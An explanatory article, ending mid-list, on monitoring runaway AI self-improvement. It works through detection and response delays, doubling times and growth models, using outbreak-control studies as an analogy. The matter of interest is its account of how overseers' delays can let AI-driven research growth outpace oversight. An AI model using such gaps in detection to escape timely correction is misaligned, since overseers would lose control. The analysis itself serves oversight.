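# Detection delay and growth rate in monitoring for runaway AI self-improvement

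## What runaway self-improvement is and why delay matters

Runaway self-improvement is a possible course of AI development in which AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors, the successors speed it up further, and progress compounds faster than the people overseeing it can notice and respond. Nobody has yet observed it, but AI companies are handing a growing share of their research to their own models, and in 2026 they and outside evaluators published measurements of how much. Whether such monitoring could give warning in time depends, as in outbreak control, on how fast the process grows and how long people take to notice and act.

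### From Good's argument to automated research

I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that far outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better machine than any human could, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought human survival depended on building such a machine early. He also called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition quoted in Scribner (2026), *What "RSI" means*.

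Good gives a reason to expect each machine to design a better one, but he does not specify how much better or how long each round takes, and the explosion depends on both. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% better than itself, that successor designs one 5% better, the next gain is 2.5%, and so on. Improvement continues forever, but the total gain never exceeds about 21%. If every machine instead manages a 10% gain and each round takes a year, capability doubles about every seven years. That growth is exponential, but it would leave people plenty of time to respond. An alarming explosion requires short rounds and gains that hold up from one round to the next.

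Good's machine also had to surpass every human at every intellectual task before the process could start. The present concern starts much earlier, when AI systems give researchers ordinary help with their work. AI research and development (AI R&D) is the scientific and engineering work that makes AI systems more capable. Automated AI R&D is the part of that work that AI systems do. It ranges from partial assistance, such as writing some of the code for an experiment, to full automation, with no human researchers.

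Recursive self-improvement is a feedback loop in which AI systems, possibly with human involvement, help build more capable successors, which then do the same. Some writers reserve the term for fully autonomous systems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* applies it to a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and adds that the company is "not there yet". The broader sense is more useful for monitoring because the loop can speed up while people are still in it, so an overseer who waits for full automation may act too late. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the nonprofit evaluator METR faulted Anthropic's risk argument for missing the possibility that research accelerates substantially before full automation.

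Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability rises once AI does most AI research. A slow takeoff would take years, leaving time for several rounds of measurement and perhaps for legislation. A fast one might take months or less. Experts disagree sharply about which to expect. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop hosted by CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University. The participants reached no consensus on whether progress was more likely to accelerate or to plateau. Their disagreement stemmed from different views of how AI research works, so new data may not settle it, and an extreme scenario may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance.

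### The automated share of AI research

The companies' own figures for late 2026 are high, but each company counts something different. Anthropic says that, as of May 2026, its AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed a set of public indicators, including one for how much of AI R&D the AI itself performs. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Claude "leads" a smaller share of this work, about 26%, and Scribner adds that it collaborates on 90%.

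OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares the running time of the company's coding agents with the working time of its researchers. In mid-August 2026 the agents ran for 3.1 workdays for every human workday; before June the ratio was below one. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that the figure adds up the hours of all the agents working in parallel, about 25 agent-hours per eight-hour day, whatever those hours achieved. It therefore does not mean that three days of research were done in one. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports from OpenAI's November update that agents finished 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

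At Google DeepMind, too, AI writes most of the production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D. At the end of November, however, the company attributed Gemini's advances to recursive self-improvement, according to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*. Both statements can be true if "recursive self-improvement" is used broadly, since agents can help build the next model without measurably speeding up the whole process. Something may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

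A high automated share does not prove runaway growth. One reason is that the work humans still do limits the speedup. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI takes over 80 days' worth of the work and does it ten times faster. The project now takes 28 days, 20 for the humans and 8 for the AI, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times as fast. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law, and Anthropic reports running into it when human code review became a bottleneck as Claude wrote more code. Another reason is that the speedup may happen only once. Growth runs away only if the faster research yields AI that speeds up research again, by enough to keep the process going.

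Estimates differ on how much overall progress speeds up when researchers become more productive. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent claimed about four times the output they would have had without AI, which Anthropic thinks is somewhat too high. The company estimated that doubling overall progress in this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes that estimate and argues that speeding up researchers' labor around fivefold would be enough, rather than the roughly fortyfold that Anthropic's reasoning would suggest. The same survey can therefore support both relaxed and alarming forecasts, depending on which estimate is used.

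Progress can also speed up for reasons that have little to do with automation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in its index of model capabilities to April 2024, around the time companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Claude was then writing at most a few percent of Anthropic's merged code. A direct measurement of pace is more informative than AI's share of the work. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and that much of the speedup was due to AI.

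### Doubling time and generation time

Doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double, and it means little unless the quantity is specified. One such quantity is the length of the tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long a person would need for them. Anthropic gives a doubling time of roughly four months for this length, down from seven in an earlier period. If a model can complete 12-hour tasks today, its successor a year from now would complete 96-hour tasks at the four-month rate, or about 39-hour tasks at the seven-month rate.

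Task length can keep doubling like this for years with human researchers doing the work, without any runaway self-improvement. An increase in the speed of research itself is more worrying. If research speed doubles, then, other things equal, a task length that used to double every four months starts doubling every two.

Generation time is the time for one trip round a feedback loop. In an epidemic it runs from one infection to the next, and in AI research from one AI improvement to its effect on later research. Suppose a company puts a new model to work in its laboratory on January 1. Researchers use it to design, train and test a successor, and the successor starts work on April 1. The generation time is three months. This leaves open how much faster the research now goes. If each trip multiplies research speed by 1.5, the speed stands at 1.5 times its starting level after three months and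 at 2.25 times after six, so it doubles in a little over five months. In general,

doubling time = generation time × ln 2 / ln m,

where m is the factor by which one trip multiplies research speed. With the same three-month trip, a factor of 1.1 gives a doubling time of about 22 months, and a factor of 4 gives six weeks. It works the other way round as well. Research speed that doubles every six months may come from one six-month trip that doubles it, or from six monthly trips that each add about 12%.

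If each trip around the loop takes six months, an overseer has only one new model to measure per doubling, and the growth arrives as one jump. If each trip takes a month, the overseer sees six smaller changes, which are individually harder to tell from noise but together give earlier hints of a trend. Some trips don't need a new model at all. In a standing test, Anthropic asks Claude to rewrite the code that trains a small model so that it runs faster, and the average speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. The company warns against reading those numbers as real training speedups, but gains of that type could help the next experiment within days. A laboratory probably contains several loops at once, with different generation times.

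### The chain of delays

Six steps separate a real change in the pace of research from an effective response, and each takes time. The times below are invented to show how they add up.

| Step | Weeks | Part of |
|---|---|---|
| The change appears in an indicator | 8 | Detection delay |
| Someone measures the indicator | 4 | Detection delay |
| Analysts confirm that the change is real | 4 | Detection delay |
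| They report the result to people who can act | 2 | Response delay |
| Those people decide | 4 | Response delay |
| The action takes effect | 4 | Response delay |

Detection delay is the time from a real change until someone monitoring for it confirms it, which is 16 weeks in the example. Response delay is the time from confirmation to an action that changes the growth, which is 10 weeks in the example. The total delay is 26 weeks, or six months. Detection delay depends on who is monitoring. If a company's staff confirm a speed-up in March and a regulator hears of it and accepts it in June, the regulator's detection delay is three months longer than the company's. The total delay is the same for both because it runs until the growth changes.

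Some of these steps are slow by nature. METR (2026) calls acceleration in capabilities "intrinsically a lagging metric", since nobody can observe it until a finished model has the capabilities. Records of daily work can be available sooner. OpenAI published its mid-August figure for agent running time on September 6, about three weeks later. Outside review takes longer. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, assessed the models of July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed their early warning threshold. It took sixteen weeks just to publish this finding, and task length nearly doubled in that time if it kept doubling every four months.

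Deciding can be slow even when the people in charge would like to act. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said he hoped for a slowdown when the company released its September figures. Anthropic observes that one company could pause immediately but would change little except who is in front. In its view, a meaningful pause needs several leading laboratories in more than one country to stop under the same conditions, and each to be able to verify that the others have stopped.

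A delay matters more when the doubling time is shorter. If research speed doubles every T months, it grows by a factor of 2^(D/T) during a total delay of D months. Over the six-month delay in the table, a doubling time of two years raises research speed by about 19%, so decision-makers are still dealing with roughly the situation described to them. With a doubling time of six months, research speed doubles before the action takes effect. With a doubling time of two months it grows eightfold, and with one month, 64-fold. Most of the delay comes from training schedules, staff time and negotiations, which do not get shorter just because research has sped up.

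## How doubling time and reporting delay decide whether an outbreak is contained

Delay makes an outbreak larger by the time the response begins and lets each patient infect more people before going into isolation. The damage from a given delay depends on how fast the disease spreads, which epidemiologists work out from its reproduction number and generation time.

### The reproduction number and the growth rate

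The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new infections that one infection causes. At R = 2.5, a hundred infected people infect 250 others, who infect 625 more. An outbreak grows when R is above 1 and shrinks when R is below 1. Epidemiologists write R0 for the value in a population without immunity or control measures, and call it the effective reproduction number once either is present. Control measures lower R, and if they keep it below 1 for long enough, the disease dies out.

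R is an average, so it is a poor guide to how a handful of cases will develop. In many diseases a minority of patients cause most of the new infections, so an outbreak that starts with two or three people may die out by chance even when R is well above 1. In their 2026 review, *Infectious disease outbreak controllability*, Thompson, Bansal and colleagues warn against mistaking such luck for control. They also note that governments may use "under control" to mean eliminating the disease locally, holding R below 1, or only keeping severe cases within what hospitals can handle.

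R also leaves out time. Suppose that every infection passes to the next person after exactly T days, where T is the generation time. Cases then multiply by R every T days, which gives

growth rate r = ln R / T

The doubling time is ln 2 / r, or T × ln 2 / ln R, which is the previous section's formula with R in place of m.

If a disease has R = 2.5 and a health service needs 14 days to act, the growth in cases during that delay depends on the generation time. With a generation time of 5 days, cases double every 3.8 days and grow about 13-fold during the delay. With a generation time of 10 days, they double every 7.6 days and grow about 3.6-fold. Halving the generation time squares the growth factor (3.6 × 3.6 is about 13), and so does doubling the delay.

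Real generation times vary from one infection to the next. Wallinga and Lipsitch (2006), in *How generation intervals shape the relationship between growth rates and reproductive numbers*, derived the general relation

1/R = ∫ e^(−ra) g(a) da,

where g(a) describes how transmissions are spread over the time a since infection. The factor e^(−ra) is there because an outbreak that is growing had fewer cases a days ago than it has now. If all transmissions happen at exactly a = T, the formula reduces to R = e^(rT), the fixed case above. If generation times follow an exponential distribution, with many short ones and a few very long ones, it becomes R = 1 + rT.

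With R = 2.5 and an average generation time of 5 days, cases grow 67-fold in two weeks, doubling every 2.3 days, if generation times are exponentially distributed, compared with 13-fold if they are fixed. Infections that happen early start compounding early, and this more than makes up for the late ones. Wallinga and Lipsitch proved that a fixed generation time gives the highest R for a given growth rate. It therefore gives the slowest growth for a given R, so 13-fold is the minimum.

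In a new outbreak, officials usually know the growth rate first, because they can calculate it from daily case counts after correcting for late reports, but they have to infer R. For hepatitis C, which spreads slowly, with about 20 years between infections, the two formulas give an R of 2.9 or 6.8 for the same growth rate. The uncertainty is much smaller for influenza. In 45 American cities in 1918, the median growth rate was 0.20 per day, a doubling time of about 3.5 days. Wallinga and Lipsitch combined this with an average interval of 2.85 days between cases in Japanese households and got values of R between 1.57 and 1.77, of which 1.73 is perhaps the most accurate. The 1918 influenza therefore had a lower R than the example disease with a five-day generation time, but still doubled slightly faster.

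### A larger outbreak when the response begins

The size of an outbreak matters even if the response will push R below 1, because outbreaks often shrink much more slowly than they grew. Suppose the response brings R down from 2.5 to 0.8, with a generation time of 5 days. A two-week delay before the response lets cases grow 13-fold. Once R falls to 0.8, cases halve about every 16 days, so undoing that growth takes roughly eight weeks, and the restrictions have to stay in place all that time.

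A large outbreak can also make less burdensome measures infeasible. Isolating patients and tracing their contacts burdens relatively few people, but it takes staff, tests and isolation rooms for every case. Thompson and colleagues note that this approach may contain an outbreak while cases are few, but become infeasible once they exceed the capacity for testing or tracing. Authorities are then left with measures for the whole population, such as masks or limits on gatherings. The effect of these measures depends less on the size of the outbreak, but they often place a heavy burden on society.

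Even a perfect response takes time to reduce hospital admissions. Suppose infections double every 3.8 days and patients reach hospital 11 days after infection. If all transmission stopped today, daily admissions would still rise more than sevenfold, because the people who will need those beds are already infected. A government that wants to keep admissions below some limit must therefore act when admissions are at about a seventh of that limit. Thompson and colleagues report that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, demand for health care kept rising after effective controls were in place.

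Pei, Kandula and Shaman were among several groups that estimated how many COVID-19 infections and deaths earlier action would have prevented. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States* (2020), they fitted a transmission model to reported infections, deaths and data on people's movements, and estimated how far transmission fell in each county between March 15 and May 3, 2020. They then simulated the epidemic with the same reductions happening earlier. The preprint, as summarized in Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* (2020), estimated that acting one to two weeks earlier would have prevented 62% of reported infections (95% confidence interval 55% to 68%) and 55% of reported deaths (46% to 62%).

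The size of the effect is unsurprising. Averting 62% of infections reduces them by a factor of about 2.6. Acting one week earlier has the same effect if infections double every five days, as does acting two weeks earlier if they double every ten. In the model, a slower return to distancing after a relaxation also led to a stronger rebound.

The exact figures are open to doubt. The reviewers in Johns Hopkins' *Differential Effects of Intervention Timing on COVID-19 Spread in the United States* objected that the study treats all the interventions as one package and that its results apply mostly to densely populated metropolitan areas. The simulation also assumes that people would have changed their behavior just as much a week or two earlier, when far fewer had died. That seems optimistic, since people follow public health measures more closely when they think the danger is serious.

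Other models give similar results. *Transmission dynamics model and the coronavirus disease 2019 epidemic*, a review, describes a German study by Dehning and colleagues in which moving social distancing by five days in either direction changed cumulative cases at least threefold. It also describes projections by Yang and colleagues of about 41,000 cases by the end of April if interventions came five days earlier, and about 352,000 if they came five days later. Both results would be expected if cases doubled roughly every three days. The data help estimate how fast cases grew, but the results are not really independent evidence that a few days matter, because any model with exponential growth implies that they do.

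### Infections before isolation

Slow isolation also raises R. Suppose patients with a disease are infectious for ten days and infect one person every four days on average, so that R is 2.5 without isolation. Symptoms appear after two days. If every patient isolates as soon as symptoms appear, each infects an average of 0.5 others and the outbreak dies out. If they all wait two more days, each infects an average of one other person and the outbreak stays the same size. If they wait three days, the average is 1.25 and the outbreak keeps growing, even though every patient isolates.

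Fraser, Riley and colleagues (2004), in *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable*, turned this into a general condition. They write θ for the share of transmission that happens before the infected person has symptoms, including transmission from people who never develop any. If a fraction ε of patients isolate as soon as symptoms appear, R falls from R0 to

R0 × (1 − ε + εθ).

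With perfect isolation, ε is 1, the expression becomes R0 × θ, and the outbreak shrinks only if θ is less than 1/R0. For R0 = 2.5 the limit is 40%, so if more than 40% of transmission happens before symptoms, isolating every patient as soon as symptoms appear will not stop the disease. The limit falls to 33% when 90% of patients isolate and to 20% when 75% do.

If patients isolate some days after their symptoms begin, θ in the same formula must include all transmission before isolation. A delay can therefore only raise θ, and may make a disease uncontrollable even if it was controllable in principle. Fraser and colleagues estimated both quantities for four infections.

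| Infection | R0 | Share of transmission before symptoms (θ) | Limit for perfect isolation (1/R0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | under 11% | 25–50% |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | under 20% | 10–25% |
| Pandemic influenza | under 21 | 30–50% | above 5% |
| HIV | up to about 5 | above 80% | above 20% |

SARS, which spread internationally in 2003 and killed about 800 people, was the easiest of the four to control. Even with the least favorable values in the table, patients perfectly isolated when symptoms began would have infected only 0.44 others each, on average. The amount of virus in patients peaked five to ten days after they fell ill, so hospitals had time to isolate them before they became most infectious. SARS could therefore be controlled even though patients in Hong Kong took two days or more to reach a hospital, a delay that shortened as public announcements urged people to report early.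 Isolation alone might not contain smallpox, but the model predicts that adding contact tracing would.

Influenza is harder to classify. Fraser and colleagues had only an upper limit for its R0, from an outbreak in a boys' boarding school, and they based their timing of infectiousness on an unpublished experiment in a Soviet laboratory. If R was about 1.73, as Wallinga and Lipsitch estimated for 1918, the limit for θ is 58%. Influenza's 30–50% would then fall below the limit, so in theory perfect and immediate isolation would contain pandemic influenza.

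In practice, influenza spreads too fast to be contained by isolating patients. Under the infectiousness and symptom curves that Fraser and colleagues assign to it, about 35% of transmission happens before symptoms begin. If patients isolate one day after symptoms begin, 54% happens before isolation, and if they isolate after two days, 70% does. Health workers would have little more than a day to isolate every patient in the country, and even less if they missed any. A person who feels ill at work and waits until evening to go home has already used much of that time. Tracing contacts is no easier, since people develop symptoms about two days after infection and are infectious for only three or four days.

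COVID-19 resembles influenza more than SARS in this respect. *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks* attributes 48% of transmission to people who have not yet developed symptoms and another 3.4% to people who never will, assuming that 17.9% of infections are asymptomatic. Together, these shares are well above the 40% limit for an R0 of 2.5. In the study's simulations, more than a quarter of the population caught the disease even when every patient with symptoms isolated immediately.

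Fraser's condition is a rule of thumb, as Thompson and colleagues point out, and it can mislead in both directions. Mass testing finds infected people who have no symptoms, so a disease with a high θ may still be controllable. Vague or mild symptoms make control harder, because patients may not realize they should isolate. The measured value of θ can also rise during a successful response, because as more patients with symptoms stay home, a growing share of the remaining infections comes from people without symptoms. A rise in θ therefore does not necessarily mean that the response is failing.

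### How quickly contact tracers have to work

Contact tracers ask each patient for the names of recent contacts and try to find those people before they develop symptoms or infect anyone else. For this to work, tracing has to be faster than transmission, and two modeling studies from 2020 estimated how much faster.

Hellewell, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Feasibility of controlling COVID-19 outbreaks by isolation of cases and contacts*, simulated outbreaks person by person. Each case infected a random number of others unless isolated first. They started outbreaks with 5, 20 or 40 cases, set R0 at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5, and varied the share of contacts traced from 0% to 100%. The delay from symptoms to isolation averaged either 3.8 days, as in the late phase of the SARS outbreak in Singapore, or 9.1 days, as in the first phase of COVID-19 in Wuhan. They ran every combination 1,000 times. They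 counted an outbreak as controlled if no new infections occurred between weeks 12 and 16, and treated any outbreak that reached 5,000 cases as too large to control.

Their central scenario had 20 initial cases, an R0 of 2.5 and 15% of transmission before symptoms. When tracers found 80% of contacts, the short delay led to control in 89% of simulations, but the long delay, which was five days longer, did so in only 31%. The number of initial cases also had a large effect, partly because a small outbreak is more likely to die out by chance. With five initial cases, the chance of control was above half even with modest tracing. With 40, tracing 80% of contacts controlled fewer than 80% of outbreaks. The researchers did not limit the tracers' workload, although they note that 100 cases with 20 contacts each would mean 2,000 people to find.

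The results were probably too optimistic for COVID-19. The model assumes that isolation stops all further transmission and that every patient with symptoms is eventually identified. Its central scenario includes no asymptomatic infections. When 10% of infections were asymptomatic, the share of simulated outbreaks controlled by tracing 80% of contacts fell from 89% to 37%. Later estimates also put the share of transmission before symptoms much higher than 15%.

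Kretzschmar, Rozhnova and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of delays on effectiveness of contact tracing strategies for COVID-19*, assumed that about 40% of transmission occurs before symptoms. They modeled a population in which social distancing had already cut R from 2.5 to 1.2, so tracing only had to bring it from 1.2 to below 1. They defined the testing delay as the time from symptoms to a positive result, and the tracing delay as the time from that result until contacts are in quarantine. With no delay and every case and contact found, R fell to 0.8. With a testing delay of three days or more, even perfect and instantaneous tracing could not bring R below 1.

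The table gives the percentage of onward transmission prevented for each patient who tests positive, assuming that tracers find 80% of the infected contacts.

| Testing delay | Isolation only | Tracing takes 3 days | Tracing is immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 days | 50.4% | 62.4% | 79.9% |
| 1 day | 35.7% | 47.3% | 68.5% |
| 3 days | 14.2% | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| 5 days | 3.8% | 5.9% | 18.4% |
| 7 days | 0.5% | 0.7% | 4.9% |

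Delays in testing reduce the share of transmission prevented more than delays in tracing do. With no delay in either, testing and tracing prevent about 80% of transmission. Adding three days to tracing lowers that share to 62%, while adding three days to testing lowers it to 42%. Testing delays matter more because the patient isn't isolated and nobody looks for the contacts until the result arrives. Faster tracing cannot make up for a long testing delay, since even immediate tracing prevents less than 5% of transmission after a seven-day wait for the test.

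Kretzschmar and colleagues also found that a phone app used by only 20% of people would reduce R by 17.6%, compared with 2.5% for conventional tracing. This comparison depends heavily on the assumption that app users get their test results on the day their symptoms start, while everyone else waits four days. Part of the app's advantage therefore comes from faster testing, which a health service could provide without an app.

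Evidence from real outbreaks is much weaker than evidence from models. *Effective contact tracing for COVID-19*, a systematic review, found 32 relevant studies, of which 18 were models. The 14 observational studies all linked tracing with better control, but the reviewers rated the certainty of their evidence as very low. Places that traced quickly also took other measures, so tracing is unlikely to explain all of their success. Hong Kong, for instance, recorded only 1,084 cases and four deaths in the first four and a half months of the pandemic. The review cautiously concludes that health workers have two to three days from a patient's first symptoms to isolate the patient and quarantine at least 80% of the contacts.

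### The 7-1-7 target

These studies measure delay patient by patient. Public health agencies also need to know how quickly they detect and respond to an outbreak as a whole, and since 2020 many have adopted the 7-1-7 target, developed by the health organization Resolve to Save Lives. It gives a health system seven days from the first case to detect an outbreak, one more day to notify the public health authorities, and another seven days to complete the early response (Global Health NOW, 2026). *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 metrics*, a study of Cambodia, adds that the early response consists of seven specified actions, including an initial investigation and an epidemiological analysis. Agencies can therefore check whether a response is complete.

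The target allows a total of 15 days for any disease. In that time, an outbreak with R = 2.5 grows about fourfold if the generation time is 10 days and about 16-fold if it is 5 days. Influenza at its 1918 growth rate would grow 20-fold. The target leaves ample time for a slow disease, but a health system can meet it in full and still respond too late to a fast one. The delay until growth changes may also be longer than 15 days, because completing an investigation does not in itself slow transmission.

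Few health systems reliably meet even this standard. According to Resolve to Save Lives, half the world's countries have adopted the target or are moving toward it. The organization also summarizes five studies of 1,680 outbreaks between 2013 and 2025 in Cambodia, Liberia, South Sudan, Thailand and Zambia, in which none of the five health systems met the target every time.

The largest set of figures is from Thailand. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* covers 1,435 events from January 2024 to June 2025. Among events with the necessary dates, Thai health workers met the detection target in 85%, the notification target in 73% and the response target in 83%. They met all three in only 50%, close to the 52% one would expect if delays at each step were independent of delays at the others.

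The step most often late depends on the disease. For dangerous and emerging diseases in Thailand it was detection, which was on time in 71% of events, compared with 99% for response. For respiratory infections it was notification, which was on time in 60%. 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* found that for vaccine-preventable diseases it was the response. Health authorities detected 73% of these outbreaks on time and reported 78% on time, but completed only 39% of early responses within seven days. They met the full target in 23% of these outbreaks, compared with 40% of others. The figure was 9% for diphtheria and zero for polio. More surveillance would do little for such outbreaks, since health authorities mostly know about them already.

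Some of the reasons are organizational. The 7-1-7 Alliance found that coordination problems delayed nearly two-thirds of responses to 52 cholera outbreaks in six countries. The Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* reports that in Liberia, poorly trained health workers hindered detection, bad network coverage hindered notification, and late laboratory reports hindered the response.

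All these percentages probably overstate how well the health systems perform, because the worst delays tend to be missing from the data. In Thailand, only 58% of events had the dates needed to judge all three targets. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports that Liberia detected 97 of 134 events on time, with a median time to detection of six days and a maximum of 69. But health officials had left out four other outbreaks, mainly because laboratory confirmation was severely delayed. They had no reagents to test for mpox and had to send yellow fever samples abroad. Outbreaks that died out before anyone noticed them are also missing, because they have no detection date.

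Unless officials record the dates of an outbreak's emergence, detection, notification and response, they may know that the response came too late but not which step to speed up. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 target for timely outbreak detection* found that in South Sudan, before the country adopted the target in August 2023, only two of the nine outbreaks that officials later assessed had all four dates. After adoption, seven of nine did.

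Five quantities carry over from outbreaks to AI research: the generation time, the growth rate, the delay at each step, the share of growth that happens before anyone can act, and R, whose counterpart in AI research is the recursive reproduction number.

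## How fast AI self-improvement could grow

Epidemiologists can estimate the reproduction number, R, from how fast case counts rise. Nobody can yet do the same for AI research, because AI's contribution to its own improvement is hard to separate from everything else that makes AI better. Estimates of how fast self-improvement could grow therefore come from mathematical models, in which small changes to the assumptions can determine whether growth fades or runs away.

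### The growth equation

Many models start from an equation that Toby Ord examines in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026):

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is some measure of AI capability, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the overall pace. The exponent r determines how much a better AI speeds up further improvement. It is unrelated to the epidemic growth rate, which is also written r.

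If r is 0, better AI doesn't help, and A rises by the same amount every year. If r is 1, doubling A doubles the speed, so growth is exponential and the doubling time stays constant. In general, each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first takes six months. With r = 0.5, the next three take 8.5, 12 and 17 months. With r = 1.5, they take 4.2, 3 and 2.1 months, shrinking so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into about 20 months.

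Researchers who use the equation expect it to describe the growth of capability only until some limit that the equation leaves out starts to constrain that growth. They don't expect capability to become infinite, but it could still rise enormously before then.

Diminishing returns to research lower r. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones modeled research as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β),

where L is the number of researchers and δ their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above 0 because people find the easy ideas first. With a fixed number of researchers, A grows more slowly than an exponential.

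AI changes this by supplying researchers. Let A be the computational efficiency of AI systems that do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so L is proportional to A and r becomes 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, because the added researchers then more than make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

### Software progress on fixed hardware

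Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies this reasoning to a case where AI has automated all AI research but the number of chips stays fixed. It illustrates the feedback with one AI researcher that writes a paper a month. After two papers, AI software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers.

Whether progress then speeds up or slows down depends on how many papers each further doubling takes. If each doubling needs three times as many papers as the last (2, 6, 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress keeps slowing. If each needs only 1.5 times as many (2, 3, 4.5), they take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and the calculation reaches infinity after eight months. The dividing line is a factor of two, where the work and the workforce grow equally fast.

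To assess whether software progress would speed up, Forethought asks how many times software doubles in efficiency or equivalent capability each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress speeds up if this number is above 1. Epoch AI estimates it at 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the data efficiency of reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems.

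Forethought raises these figures to between 1 and 4 for AI software as a whole, because they leave out new capabilities and improvements made after a model's main training. It then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2, because researchers' computing power was also growing every year during the past progress. Both adjustments are judgments, and either is large enough to move the estimate across the threshold for acceleration. The evidence makes software-driven acceleration plausible but can't establish that it would happen.

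Software progress could be very fast even if it eventually fizzles. Forethought put the doubling time of software efficiency at about six months and guessed that full automation might cut it to a month or two. Suppose the first doubling takes one month. With returns of 0.7, below the threshold of 1, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software still improves eightfold in about four months and roughly 30-fold in ten. With returns of 3, the next four doublings take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days. In either case, overseers with a total delay of six months would be too late to affect the first eightfold improvement.

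### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, drop the assumption that AI does all the research. They ask when progress would keep speeding up without any growth in outside inputs such as human labor and training compute. Their condition is that three quantities, multiplied together, exceed 1:

- the percentage by which algorithmic efficiency grows for each 1% growth in research effort
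- the percentage by which research effort grows for each 1% growth in AI capability
- the percentage by which capability grows for each 1% growth in algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. The paper estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the ratio of their growth rates is 1. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Data from past models suggest that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points.

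The effect of capability on research effort is the least certain of the three, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it must be for each doubling of efficiency to come at least as quickly as the last. They find that each additional ECI point must raise research effort by at least 15%. At that rate, 4.5 points roughly double research effort, which is just enough to keep the doubling time constant. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

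The best available estimate is a gain of about 9% per point of Claude's score. It assumes that AI gave Anthropic's staff little or no help in February 2025 and that the fourfold gain they later reported in a survey was accurate. Claude's score rose by 16 points over that period. The true average may be lower, because the survey probably overstated the gain and research also depends on compute. On these figures, AI progress does not yet sustain its own acceleration.

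But that conclusion is fragile. An average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. If output reached 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points and four times over the last six, the overall average is still 9%, but the average for the last six is about 18%. The threshold is also uncertain. The paper cites another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% average. But OpenAI reported that the share of its research compute devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so research effort may be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues call their calculation very rough and don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

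Meeting the condition once does not guarantee that acceleration continues. If the code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency, however good it gets at the task. According to the paper, growth will probably come in spurts that end at such limits, because AI will be better at some parts of model development than at others.

### Burtsev's recursive reproduction number

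Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, adds the delay before an improvement leads to better research. His measure of capability, x, is based on the cost of completing a fixed set of research tasks to a fixed standard. The measure is logarithmic, so x rises by 0.69 each time all the costs halve.

Suppose a new model raises x by 0.1, meaning costs fall by about 10%. This gain then passes around the loop.

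1. **Recursive gain (a)** is how strongly better AI raises later research productivity if nothing gets in the way. With a = 3, productivity rises by 35%.
2. **The surviving share (χ)** is the part of the gain that makes it through review, testing, training and deployment. If half survives, productivity rises by only 16%.
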